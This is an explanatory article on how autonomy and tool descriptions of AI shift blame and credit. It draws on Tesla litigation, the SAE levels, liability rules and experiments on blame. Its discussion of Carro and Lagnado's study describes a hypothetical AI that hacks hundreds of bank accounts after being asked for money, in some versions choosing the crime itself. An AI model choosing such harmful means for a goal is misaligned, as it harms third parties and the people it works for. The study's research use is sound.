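# How companies and users shift descriptions of AI autonomy to move blame and credit

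## What it means to call a system autonomous or a tool

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does part of a job that a person used to do, people have to decide who or what gets the credit or blame for the result. An autonomy description is a statement that the system decided or acted by itself, while a tool description is a statement that the system is an instrument under a person's control. The choice matters because a machine cannot pay damages or lose its job, so someone else has to bear those consequences, and the description influences who does.

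The carmaker Tesla has described its cars both as autonomous and as tools under a driver's control. In October 2016, according to Claims Journal (2023), it released a promotional video of one of its cars with a tagline that ended "The car is driving itself." In August 2025, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, Tesla (2025) argued that its drivers keep "ultimate control" and that "the car wasn't driving itself" in the moments before the impact.

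### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Researchers who study AI agents (programs built around an AI model that can take actions, such as running code or filling in a web form) treat autonomy as a matter of degree. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper distinguishes autonomy from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out and grows with the range of software the agent can use. By these definitions, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs calculations all day unsupervised has less agency but more autonomy than one that has a browser and a code editor but asks before it acts.

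Feng and colleagues' scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the model, software tools, computer and request the same at every level. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page. A collaborator splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives feedback on the agent's plan but cannot take over the work. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs, for example, a password or a sign-off on a consequential step. An observer has an activity log and an off-switch. So "the AI acted on its own" partly describes a setting that somebody chose. Others could also check the claim. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a task without help, then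 adding help in stages until it reaches a set success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate is the measure of its autonomy.

Other scales exist, but they are not equivalent. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for the remote operation of undersea equipment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) identifies three measures in current use: the agent's task performance, the agent's role and the user's role. The same label can therefore mean different things. On a scale by Morris and colleagues based on the agent's role, "consultant" means that the AI contributes only when a person invokes it. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the human is the "consultant" and the agent leads.

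Four questions clarify what "autonomous" and "tool" mean in a given case: who set the goal, who chose the steps, who could intervene while the system ran, and who granted it permissions, such as access to money, accounts, files or a vehicle's steering. Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. The shop sets the goal and allows payments of up to $200 without approval. The agent picks which orders to look up and what to offer, and an employee who is watching can stop it. Both "the agent decided to refund that customer" and "the shop was using a tool" are partly right, because the agent chose the steps while the shop set the goal and granted the permissions.

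Most current agents fall in this middle ground. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to cut supply-chain costs without adding new vendors. The user sets the goal and a constraint, and the agent decides how to meet them. They write that attribution would be easy at either extreme, since the human would get all the credit for a creative work made with a mere tool and none for one made by a fully autonomous system. In between, they think it is often impossible in practice to trace who or what contributed each part. By contrast, *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense, because people set their purposes from outside and developers build in even the randomness in a chatbot's answers. Calling such a system an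 independent agent draws attention away from the organisations that program, buy and deploy it.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Autonomy in the graded sense does not require intention, so a system can run unsupervised for a week and still lack agency as a philosopher would define it. But the stricter position is right that a system's choosing its own steps does not, by itself, show who should answer for the result.

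### The driving levels

Cars have the most settled scale. The engineering standards body SAE International sorts driving features into six levels. At Level 0 the car only warns or helps for a moment, as automatic emergency braking does. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 feature, usually called driver assistance, does both while the human supervises at all times. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving, in which the system does the whole driving task. A Level 3 system does this under set conditions, and the human must take over on request. A Level 4 system, such as a local driverless taxi, also works under set conditions but doesn't ask the human to take over. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere in all conditions. The chart in SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) puts the main boundary between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 it reads "You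 are driving", even with feet off the pedals, and from Level 3 it reads "You are not driving", even in the driver's seat.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to the feature in use at the time, so one car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and at Level 3 on another. It also defines a person's "role" as what the design expects of them, so a driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver while neglecting it. In later disputes, the level therefore establishes who was supposed to be driving, but not who actually was.

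The SAE levels also don't settle who is liable. An older summary, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, calls them "technical rather than legal". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that both sides in the Florida case agreed that Tesla's system was Level 2. A jury still put part of the fault on Tesla.

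### Developer, deployer and user

Three parties are involved in what an AI system does. The developer is the company that builds the system or the model inside it. The deployer is the organization that puts the system to work and sets its permissions. The user is the person who operates or instructs it in a given case. In the refund example, a software firm is the developer, the shop is the deployer and the employee at the screen is the user. One company can be both developer and deployer, as when a carmaker runs its own driverless taxis. A private car owner is a user with no separate deployer, since the carmaker decides where the system will switch on.

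The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction in slightly different terms. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, calls the developer a "provider" and defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Under the same article, a provider's promotional and sales statements help determine a system's legal "intended purpose".

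Contracts divide responsibility among the companies and users involved before anything goes wrong. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of the terms of service of AI coding tools, treats these terms as how providers put accountability into practice, by defining ownership, responsibilities, disclaimers and constraints. A customer may therefore have seen a system advertised as autonomous and then accepted terms that describe it as a tool.

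### Blame, credit, fault and liability

Blame is a judgment that someone is responsible for a bad outcome, and anyone can make it, including a manager, a newspaper or the person who got hurt. Credit is the same kind of judgment about a good outcome, and it can bring sales, pay or ownership of a creative work. Fault is the share of legal responsibility, often a percentage, that a court assigns to a party. Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm. One often occurs without another. An employer can be liable for harm caused by a careless employee without having been careless itself, and the public can blame a company for weeks over something no court would hear a case about.

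Courts turn percentages of fault into damages under one of two rules. Suppose a pedestrian's injuries come to $1 million, and a jury finds the driver 67 percent at fault and the carmaker 33 percent. Under proportionate liability, each owes only its own share, so the carmaker pays $330,000, and the pedestrian never gets the other $670,000 if the driver has no money or insurance. Under joint and several liability, as IRMI's *Joint and Several Liability* defines it, the injured person can collect the full award, but only once, from any defendant found liable to any extent. The pedestrian can collect the whole $1 million from the carmaker, which must then try to recover the driver's share. NAMIC's *Joint and Several Liability*, published by the insurers' trade body, calls that rule unfair because a company with a small share of the fault may end up paying for everyone. Under the proportionate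 rule, the victim bears the loss when the party most at fault can't pay.

The percentages in the example come from a federal jury's August 2025 verdict in the Tesla case, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports, although the driver had already settled and was not a defendant. Florida follows the proportionate rule and lets a defendant ask for part of the fault to go to someone outside the lawsuit, under the comparative-fault section of the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025). HPY Law's *How Settlement Credits Work* explains that the rule covers product claims as well as ordinary negligence, while joint and several liability survives for a few kinds of case, such as intentional wrongs.

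These rules determine how much money a description can save a carmaker. In a proportionate state, each percentage point of fault that the carmaker shifts onto the driver saves it one percent of the damages, or $10,000 in the example. Where joint and several liability applies and the driver cannot pay, cutting the carmaker's share of the fault from 33 percent to 10 saves it nothing, and only a finding of no fault would save it money. More is at stake when the injured person is the user, because in most states a driver with 67 percent of the fault would collect nothing. Marquette Law School notes that most fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot have killed the Tesla's own driver.

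### Who gains from which description

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a familiar default for ordinary machines, in which people hold the operator responsible, and sometimes the manufacturer when the machine departs from its specification. Under this default, describing a system as a tool keeps responsibility for an accident with the operator. The table lists what each party stands to gain, but it doesn't show whether people act on those incentives.

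| Party | When selling or claiming credit | After a failure | Who answers, if others accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Autonomy: "it does the job by itself" | Tool: "the customer was in control" | Deployer or user |
| Deployer | Autonomy, to advertise a modern service; tool, to credit its own staff | Autonomy: "the AI did it"; or a tool that an employee misused | Developer, the employee, or nobody |
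| User | Tool: "I did this, with a tool" | Autonomy: "the AI did it" | Developer or deployer |
| Injured person | Little at stake | Whichever leads to a party that can pay | A party with money or insurance |

The column for failures follows from each party's place in the chain. A developer acts long before the accident, so it clears itself by attributing the decision to a human who acted later. A user acts last and can only blame the machine. A deployer can blame either the machine or its own staff. When it blames its staff, responsibility falls on whoever was nearest the controls, a position the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the moral crumple zone. This pattern is older than AI. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) found that, in the history of autopilot and cruise control, humans were still held responsible even as automation took over more of what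 they did.

Calling an AI system "only a tool" excuses its developer and makes its user responsible. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) examined how designers and software developers work with large language models. Participants mostly described the models as tools when they wanted to keep the final decision and answer for it. One engineer wanted to be able to "stand behind the decision". But participants also blamed errors on the tool's limits rather than their own judgment, so calling it a tool excused them a little too.

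Developers can sometimes benefit from describing a system as autonomous after a failure, too. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper, describes how an agent's own choices, and those of further agents it sets to work, blur the causal link between a user's general instruction and the harm, which shields the people involved. The argument is risky for a developer, since a company that says its product did something nobody told it to do comes close to admitting a defect. According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

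### A test for a real shift

Two statements about AI count as a shift when the same party made incompatible claims about the same function of the same system in the same period, and the stakes were different each time. Two different statements from one company do not prove that it changed its story to suit the occasion, because its products may have changed or it may sell several.

The condition about function matters because a car may steer itself but be unable to stop at a junction, so its maker can truthfully boast of the steering and disclaim the stopping. Incompatibility is the hardest condition to meet. Two descriptions are incompatible when they give different answers to who set the goal, chose the steps, could intervene or granted the permissions. "The agent chose the steps" and "the customer set the goal" can both be true. Labels are a poor guide to incompatibility. *Who Acts, Who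 Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of the language of research on generative AI in higher education, found that writing which presented AI as a tool contained the most verbs with the AI as the actor, because such writing tends to list capabilities. The condition about stakes, met for example when a buyer hears the first description and a judge or an angry customer hears the second, separates a shift that benefits the speaker from carelessness.

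The two Tesla statements do not fully pass the test. The video showed a Model X, and Tesla's director of Autopilot software testified that it was not driving itself with technology the company had deployed. The crash involved a 2019 Model S, and the courtroom sentence covers only about the last twenty seconds, when the driver had his foot on the accelerator and had overridden the car's speed control. Both statements could be true, since one describes a staged film and the other describes a drive in Key Largo two and a half years later. The stakes plainly differed, but a stronger comparison would be between what Tesla told buyers about the 2019 system and what it told the court about it.

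## How people divide blame between humans and machines

A company gains from describing an AI system differently only if the new description changes whom people blame. Psychologists study this mainly by having participants read vignettes, short stories about a harm, and rate how much blame each party deserves. Because the participants are outside observers with nothing at stake, their answers can show how a juror or a newspaper reader might respond to "the AI did it", but not why a company would say it.

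### The path model of blame

Several of these experiments draw on the path model of blame, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe described in 2012 and developed further in *A Theory of Blame* (2014). In this model, someone who notices that an event has broken a norm first asks whether an agent caused it. If nobody did, as when a branch falls on a car, the process stops. If somebody did, the observer asks whether they acted intentionally. An intentional act draws very little blame if the agent's reasons justify it and the most blame if they don't. For an unintentional act, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have done so (capacity).

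Suppose the refund agent in the earlier example sends a fraudster $180, which is within its $200 limit, while an employee watches the screen. The employee didn't intend the loss, so blame depends on obligation and capacity. The model predicts a good deal of blame if the employee's job was to look out for fraud and the request sat on the screen for a minute, but very little if the payment went through in half a second. The shop's owner may have been at home, but could have prevented the loss months earlier, when setting the limit.

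Describing a machine as autonomous mostly affects the early steps of judging blame. "The agent decided to pay" makes the machine a possible cause of the loss. It also presents the payment as the machine's choice, so that whatever the humans did was at most unintentional. It can affect judgments of capacity too, if listeners take it to mean that nobody could have stepped in. Describing the machine as a tool removes it as a possible cause and leaves the person who used it. Neither description settles obligation. If a shop tells its customers that the agent acted alone, they still don't know whether somebody should have been checking it.

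*Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, an article on the same model, adds that communities expect people to back up the blame they express with evidence, because blaming burdens everyone involved. The model's steps specify what counts as evidence. When a company describes its system after a failure, it supplies some of that evidence, often about events outsiders could not see.

*Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply that Barbara Spellman co-wrote, disputes that observers work through the steps in order. It argues that the process may run in both directions and repeat, with judgments of cause and blame influencing each other. *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* (Niemi and Young, 2014) suggests that some cases may be exceptions to standard models of blame. Observers may also skip capacity when they judge drivers. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports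 that people blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. Drivers who supervise automation for long periods lose track of the road, and a sudden failure may not leave them time to recover.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

People can blame a machine itself only if they treat it as something that can act. Research on mind perception divides the mental capacities people see in others into agency (awareness, thinking and planning) and experience (feelings). "Agency" here means what an observer sees in the system, whatever the system can really do. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports that people tend to see some agency in AI but almost no experience.

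Joo tested whether seeing more of a mind in an AI moves blame onto it. In the first study, 180 people read three stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point participants gave the AI on a seven-point scale of perceived mind, they assigned it about four percentage points more responsibility and the company about three less. This was a correlation, so it may be that people who already wanted to blame the AI saw more of a mind in it.

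The other two studies varied how the AI was described. In one, 163 people read about an AI that had wrongly ranked people for vaccines or censored important news. Some read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee and had a dog, and others got no such details. The human-like description raised the AI's blame by about 0.7 points out of seven, but it did not reliably change blame for anyone else. In the last study, 101 people read that an AI had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Half were also told that it was named Tony, played the guitar and had "situational awareness and can make intentional decisions". Participants again had to assign shares of blame that added up to 100 percent, and this time the human-like description raised the AI's share and lowered the company's.

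That last result is weak evidence that a description can shield a company. Joo used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.04 and 0.045, and both would have been above the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test. Because the total blame was fixed, any increase for the AI also had to come from somebody else's share. Even with the human-like description, the AI got less blame than the company.

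*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) summarises another study, in which researchers wrote vignettes from publicised AI failures and asked participants how wrong each party's conduct was. When the AI in the story had broken a moral rule, participants judged the AI more harshly, but not the organisation that ran it, its programmers or its users. This doesn't necessarily mean that the AI reduced the organisation's blame, since a story about what an AI did may give readers no reason to think that the organisation broke a rule of its own. But it does show that people can condemn the behaviour of a company's system without judging the company any more harshly.

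### Mistakes at the wheel

Cars suit these experiments because a human and a machine can make the same mistake. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) wrote stories in which a car kills a pedestrian while two drivers share control. One drives and the other monitors, and either can be a human or a machine. In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course and the monitor swerves into the pedestrian, so only the monitor errs. In a "missed intervention", the main driver stays on course to hit the pedestrian and the monitor does nothing, so both err. The main analyses covered 786, 382 and 586 people in three studies. The researchers combined ratings of blame and causal responsibility, which did not differ significantly, and also combined ratings of the car and its manufacturer.

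When only one driver erred, participants blamed a human and a machine about equally, with average ratings of 53 and 50. When both erred, they blamed the machine less than the human. A machine that was the main driver got an average rating of 57 when a human monitored it and 68 when another machine did, although it did exactly the same thing in both cases. In the second study, a machine driving alone got 76, while one sharing the car with a human got 60 as the main driver and 49 as the monitor. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so a lower opinion of the machine's skill doesn't explain the gap. The gap disappeared in the third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

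Awad and colleagues see the same pattern in the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, when neither the car nor its driver braked for a truck. The press turned to a rumour that the driver had been watching a film, but investigators later found no evidence of this. Awad and colleagues warn that juries could under-react to faults in semi-autonomous cars. One crash is weak evidence for that, but the experiments suggest that a carmaker can expect less blame when an inattentive driver was also involved.

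Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, used stories without a second human and got a different result. Each participant read several stories in which a lone driver, either a human or a machine, made a mistake and crashed. Across two studies (198 and 317 participants), people blamed the machine slightly more than the human for the same mistakes, although the second study's result for simple driving situations was inconclusive. The difficulty of the situation made more difference than the type of driver. In the second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for a mistake in a simple situation, 61 in an unfamiliar one and 47 in a complex one. This fits the capacity step, since people blamed drivers less when they had less chance of avoiding the mistake.

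Franklin and colleagues tried to explain the gap. Participants thought the machine was more likely than a human to make a mistake, so they did not expect more of it. But participants who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more, so people may hold machines to a stricter standard. This is only a possibility, because trust explained less than 3 percent of the variation in blame.

Liu and Du (2022) found a similar gap in a partly automated car. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reuses their data. The 325 Chinese participants read that either the human driver or the automated system had caused a pedestrian's death. On a ten-point scale, they gave the system 7.9 for blame and the human 7.4, and the gap in their ratings for causing the death was slightly larger. Liu and Du thought that crashes caused by machines provoke stronger negative feelings, which increase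 blame. Chu and colleagues then asked 259 people in China about a supermarket's delivery vehicle that swerved to avoid another car and killed a pedestrian. The fully automated vehicle got 6.7 for blame and the human driver 5.2, but participants reported equally strong negative feelings in both cases, so the gap can occur without a difference in emotion.

People also give some responsibility to passengers who weren't driving. In *Not in Control, but Liable*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 people, comparing the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three controlled the vehicle, and each case involved the same injury to a pedestrian. Participants in China and South Korea gave the people in driverless cars more responsibility than the ordinary taxi passenger. They expected the people in driverless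 cars to foresee what might happen when using one, though they did not think those people had more control over the driving. An owner who says "the car was driving itself" may therefore still be blamed for choosing to use it.

### A tool that shares responsibility

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) tested a system that, unlike a driverless car, only gives warnings. The 746 participants read a story in which a driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches from the right with priority. An AI assistant, when switched on, alerts the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants read a version with or without a crash and rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

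After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been on than if it had been off, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. The assistant's rating was still 68 points below the driver's. When the driver avoided the crash, having the assistant on lowered the driver's rating by 43 points and raised the assistant's by 137, so the two were about equal. The assistant was rated 86 points more responsible for a good outcome than for a bad one, while the driver's rating hardly changed. Participants agreed throughout that the assistant was a tool, but they still held it partly responsible. A company that calls its product a tool will therefore not necessarily stop people from giving the product credit or blame.

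A company selling such a system benefits from this credit, since the product gets much of the praise for good outcomes while the driver keeps most of the blame for bad ones. Longin and colleagues point to a similar pattern with human advisers, who get more credit for good results than blame for bad ones. Another possible explanation is that people need to see an intention before they blame, but not before they praise.

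In a follow-up study, 194 people read the crash story with an ordinary mechanical warning system in place of the AI. They did not rate this system as more responsible when it was switched on, and its rating stayed 110 points below the driver's. Longin and colleagues conclude that responsibility is shared only when AI is involved. The evidence for this is clear in the system's rating but less clear in the driver's, which was 28 points lower with the AI on and 17 points lower with the mechanical system on, though the 17-point difference was not significant in their main model. The comparison is also between separate studies with different participants.

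### When the AI chooses the crime

The experiments so far mostly concern accidents, but Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied a deliberate harm and varied how much the AI decided for itself. In their story, an AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts to get money for a user. In the low-agency version, the user sets both the goal and the means by ordering the hacking. In the medium version, the user asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI picks the method. In the high version, the user only mentions wanting money for a political campaign, and the AI decides to seek it. About 160 people in the UK and the US each read one version and rated the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100.

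| Who chose what | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User set the goal and the means | 87 | 47 |
| User set the goal, AI chose the means | 50 | 74 |
| AI set both | 49 | 73 |

Blame shifted substantially when the AI chose the method, but it did not shift further when the AI decided on its own to seek money. One reason may be that the versions differ in more than the AI's autonomy. In the low-agency version, the user orders a crime and the text calls him "malicious", while in the other two he has done nothing obviously wrong. His blame could have dropped as much because he lacked criminal intent as because the AI acted independently, and the path model would predict a large drop from the lack of intent alone.

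Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the bank. People rated the human hacker's blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI hacker in the original story. They blamed the human more for the same deliberate act, whereas Franklin and colleagues found the reverse for driving mistakes. Carro and Lagnado attribute their result to people seeing humans as freer to refuse an instruction or form their own plan.

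In another study, Carro and Lagnado added the developer, who had either ignored a safety test showing that the AI could attack banks or had never run one. Participants gave the developer a large causal role in both cases. They blamed the AI about as much as before and the user less, most clearly when the AI had chosen the method. In the vignettes about publicised failures, by contrast, the AI's wrongness did not spread to the organisation. The obvious difference is that Carro and Lagnado told participants what the developer had done wrong, which answered the path model's obligation question. A report of the AI's behaviour leaves that question open.

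### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict disappears once the comparison is clear. The table shows who could have made the mistake and who could be blamed for it.

| Experiment | Who erred | Whom participants rated | Blame on the machine, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, missed intervention | Human and machine | Human driver; car and maker combined | Lower |
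| Awad and colleagues, bad intervention | Human or machine | Human driver; car and maker combined | About equal |
| Franklin and colleagues | A lone driver | That driver only | Higher |
| Liu and Du, in Chu and colleagues | Human or machine | Human driver, or the system and its maker together | Higher |
| Longin and colleagues, crash | A driver with a warning system | Driver and system separately | Lower |
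| Carro and Lagnado, roles swapped | Whoever chose to hack | User and AI separately | Lower |

Awad and colleagues found reduced blame for the machine only when a human had also failed. Franklin and colleagues used stories with no such human. Both results can be true if people judge a lone machine more strictly than a lone human but shift blame to the human when both fail. The same software error could then bring its maker more blame in a driverless taxi than in a car whose owner is supposed to be watching.

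That does not explain why Liu and Du found more blame for the machine when only one party erred, while Awad and colleagues found no difference. How they asked about blame may matter. Liu and Du asked one question about "the automated driving system and its manufacturer", whereas Awad and colleagues combined separate ratings of the car and the company. A participant who blames the company heavily and the car hardly at all could give a high joint rating but separate ratings with a middling average. A joint rating does not separate blame for the software from blame for the company that sold it.

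In Joo's studies, the company's share of the blame fell when participants had to divide 100 percent among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. Courts that assign percentages of fault use something like the first format. The public doesn't have to divide a fixed total of blame, so an argument that works in court may do little to protect a company's reputation.

The experiments also measure different things. Causing a harm differs from deserving blame for it, and in Carro and Lagnado's low-agency version the AI scored 62 for causing the loss but only 47 for blame. In the three studies in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), participants put some blame on AI systems but gave them weaker obligations to get decisions right than they gave developers and users. The driving experiments did not ask participants who should pay. *Blaming the Machine,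 Billing the Victim* distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility, and its mock jurors had to divide fault again once the AI was no longer an option.

Blame also depends on the kind of harm. Carro and Lagnado cite a healthcare experiment in which people blamed humans and AI similarly, and another experiment in which people blamed robots more than humans for failing to make the choice that would save the most people. People may not consistently blame machines more or less than humans.

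### Whether changing the words is enough

A company that changes its description of an AI usually can't change what happened, so the most relevant experiments keep the event the same and vary only the description. Few such experiments exist.

In their third study, Lima and colleagues tried to test whether describing an AI as more autonomous changes who gets blamed. The 538 participants read about a hospital that used an AI to decide which emergency patients to see first. Some read that the AI had learned to do this without explicit rules from its developer, and others read nothing about how it had learned. The added sentence did not significantly change blame for the AI, the developer or the hospital. But it also did not make participants see the AI as more autonomous, explaining about 1 percent of the variation in their answers about its autonomy. Lima and colleagues therefore do not conclude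 that perceived autonomy is irrelevant to blame, and earlier studies had found more blame for autonomous machines. They suggest that people's beliefs about whether programmers control a system may be hard to change.

Across all 1,153 participants in the three studies, people's views on whether machines can be blamed predicted how much they blamed the AI. Those who wrote that software can't be held responsible gave it almost no blame, while those who pointed to the AI's part in the decision blamed it about as much as its developer and user. Participants who put the responsibility on the machine also blamed its developer slightly more than others did. If these results hold outside the laboratory, "the AI decided" will persuade some listeners and strike others as an evasion.

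Another study by Carro and Lagnado changed how the AI was described. It presented the bank-hacking AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his blame fell from 50 to 28, even though his instruction was the same. The comparison is between separate samples, and the new story gave more detail about how the AI worked. Still, it suggests that a more elaborate description of a machine can make the human look less important, which is relevant to how companies write incident reports.

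Longin and colleagues' removal of the AI label and Joo's human-like descriptions bring the number of partial tests to four. In two of them, people held the machine more responsible when it was described as human-like or as AI. The only evidence that a description takes blame off the company behind the system is Joo's borderline result when participants divided a fixed total of blame. The effects on blame for users are larger, but they come from stories that changed more than the wording. None of these experiments gave two groups the same facts about who set the goal, chose the steps, could intervene and granted the permissions, then told one group that the system had acted and the other that a person had used it.

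Blame shifted most when the facts changed. In Carro and Lagnado's story, the user received 37 points less blame when he had not ordered the hacking. A listener who hears "the AI decided" may assume that nobody ordered the action or that nobody could stop it. If so, a company could shift blame by wording alone, but only until somebody produced the instructions and the logs.

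## How people describe AI when their own blame or credit is at stake

In most of the experiments above, participants judged strangers and had nothing to lose, but a user who has to explain a mistake to a manager may have a lot at stake. In such explanations, people tend to credit their successes to their own skill or effort and blame their failures on other people or circumstances, a pattern psychologists call the self-serving bias. They can do this without lying, because when the facts allow several readings, people often settle on the one that suits them and believe it, which is known as motivated reasoning.

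People can often describe an AI system's actions in several ways. Suppose a shop's AI refund agent sends $180 to a fraudster in the morning and wins back an angry customer in the afternoon, while the employee overseeing it watches and does nothing both times. The self-serving bias predicts that the employee will tell their manager "the agent paid him" about the first case and "I sorted it out" about the second.

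### Judging one's own misdeeds and other people's

Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, tested whether people judge themselves more leniently than others when an AI played a part in the wrongdoing. They ran three preregistered studies with 1,259 people in total. They expected participants to be more lenient with themselves because they would hold the AI more responsible for their own misdeeds than for someone else's.

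In the first study, 391 Americans imagined either that they owned a self-driving Tesla or that a person called Alex did. Each read two stories. In one, the owner had chosen the car's "Assertive" driving profile, and the car kept its speed through a junction and hit a pedestrian. In the other, the owner had chosen "Chill", and the car slowed to a stop and hit nobody. Participants rated how good or bad the owner should feel and how much praise or blame the owner deserved, on scales from −50 to 50. At the end, they rated the car's agency on a seven-point scale, answering questions such as how well it could feel what was happening around it.

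Participants gave themselves higher average ratings than Alex after both the crash (−32.6 against −36.0) and the safe stop (16.3 against 14.6). They also saw more agency in their own car than in Alex's (3.9 against 3.5). Dong and Bocian estimate that this difference in perceived agency accounts for about half of the average gap between self and Alex (1.3 of 2.5 points).

These differences are small. The gap after the crash is about a sixth of a standard deviation. Dong and Bocian report a partial eta squared of 0.04, meaning the gap explains about 4 percent of the variation that other factors leave unexplained. Their tests appear to count each person's four ratings as independent evidence, so the very low p-values overstate how certain the gap is. The agency rating came last, so participants may have excused themselves first and then decided the car was capable. They may also think more highly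 of a car they imagine owning.

The second study varied how easily a person could pass on responsibility. It used a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. The 587 American participants imagined that they, or someone called Riley, divided $10 after consulting Delphi, an AI system that gives moral verdicts. Some read about a player who kept $8 and others about one who split the money evenly. Everyone read one version in which Delphi had called keeping $8 ethical and one in which it had called it unethical. Dong and Bocian took both verdicts from Delphi's real output, which could reverse after a slight change to the question, such as its capitalization. The table shows the average ratings for players who kept $8.

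| Delphi's verdict on keeping $8 | Rating of oneself | Rating of Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

Participants were about nine points more lenient with themselves than with Riley when Delphi had approved of the choice, but about five points harsher when it had objected. The effect of Delphi's verdict on this gap had a partial eta squared of 0.03. Dong and Bocian also report a much larger value, 0.25, for the overall gap between self and Riley, which is hard to reconcile with averages of 3.5 and −0.5 and standard deviations of about 30.

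In the third study, 281 participants judged someone of their own or the other gender instead of themselves. This person had kept $8, either after Delphi called it ethical or without consulting any AI. When Delphi had approved, participants rated someone of their own gender −0.5 and someone of the other gender −7.6. Without Delphi, the ratings were −9.9 and −8.6. So participants favoured their own gender only when an AI had endorsed the choice, although the evidence was modest (p = 0.03, partial eta squared 0.01).

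Dong and Bocian conclude that people exploit what earlier researchers called "moral wiggle room". When it is unclear how responsible a human or an AI is, people reason about the AI's share in a way that protects their self-image. The second study is the best evidence for this, because the leniency disappeared when the AI's advice no longer offered an excuse. But Dong and Bocian did not ask participants how responsible Delphi was. Participants may have taken its approval as information about what is acceptable, and a friend's approval might have had the same effect. Dong and Bocian acknowledge that it would have been useful to compare the results with those for a neutral AI recommendation or a human adviser. They also had not expected people to judge themselves more harshly than Riley when Delphi objected. They suggest that holding oneself to a high standard can also protect one's self-image,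 but a theory that explains both leniency and harshness is hard to disprove.

All three studies used imagined cases, and participants did not choose the behaviour they judged. Nobody gained money or faced a complaint. Dong and Bocian think real self-interest could widen the gap, and they cite earlier research in which imagined and actual behaviour produced similar patterns.

### Paying to involve ChatGPT

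In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman ran a dictator game in which participants divided a real $10. Each "Allocator" decided how much to give a "Recipient" and could involve ChatGPT in the decision. ChatGPT then carried out the transfer by giving the Recipient a code needed for payment. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, so someone who cared only about money and time had no reason to do it. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT and everything else stayed the same.

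About 35 percent of Allocators involved ChatGPT, and those who did transferred significantly less money. Allocators who thought the AI bore more responsibility were more likely to involve it. "Prosocial" participants, who care more about other people's payoffs, were also more likely to involve it than "proself" ones. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that prosocial people feel worse about breaking a norm of fairness and therefore gain more from sharing the responsibility.

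The Allocators chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so its involvement may not have caused the lower transfers. Prosocial participants chose it more often, which doesn't fit the explanation that selfish people were the ones who chose it. Allocators might also have decided to keep more money first and then involved ChatGPT to feel less responsible. That would still support Tontrup and Sprigman's view that people use AI for this purpose, but it would mean that the AI didn't make them less generous.

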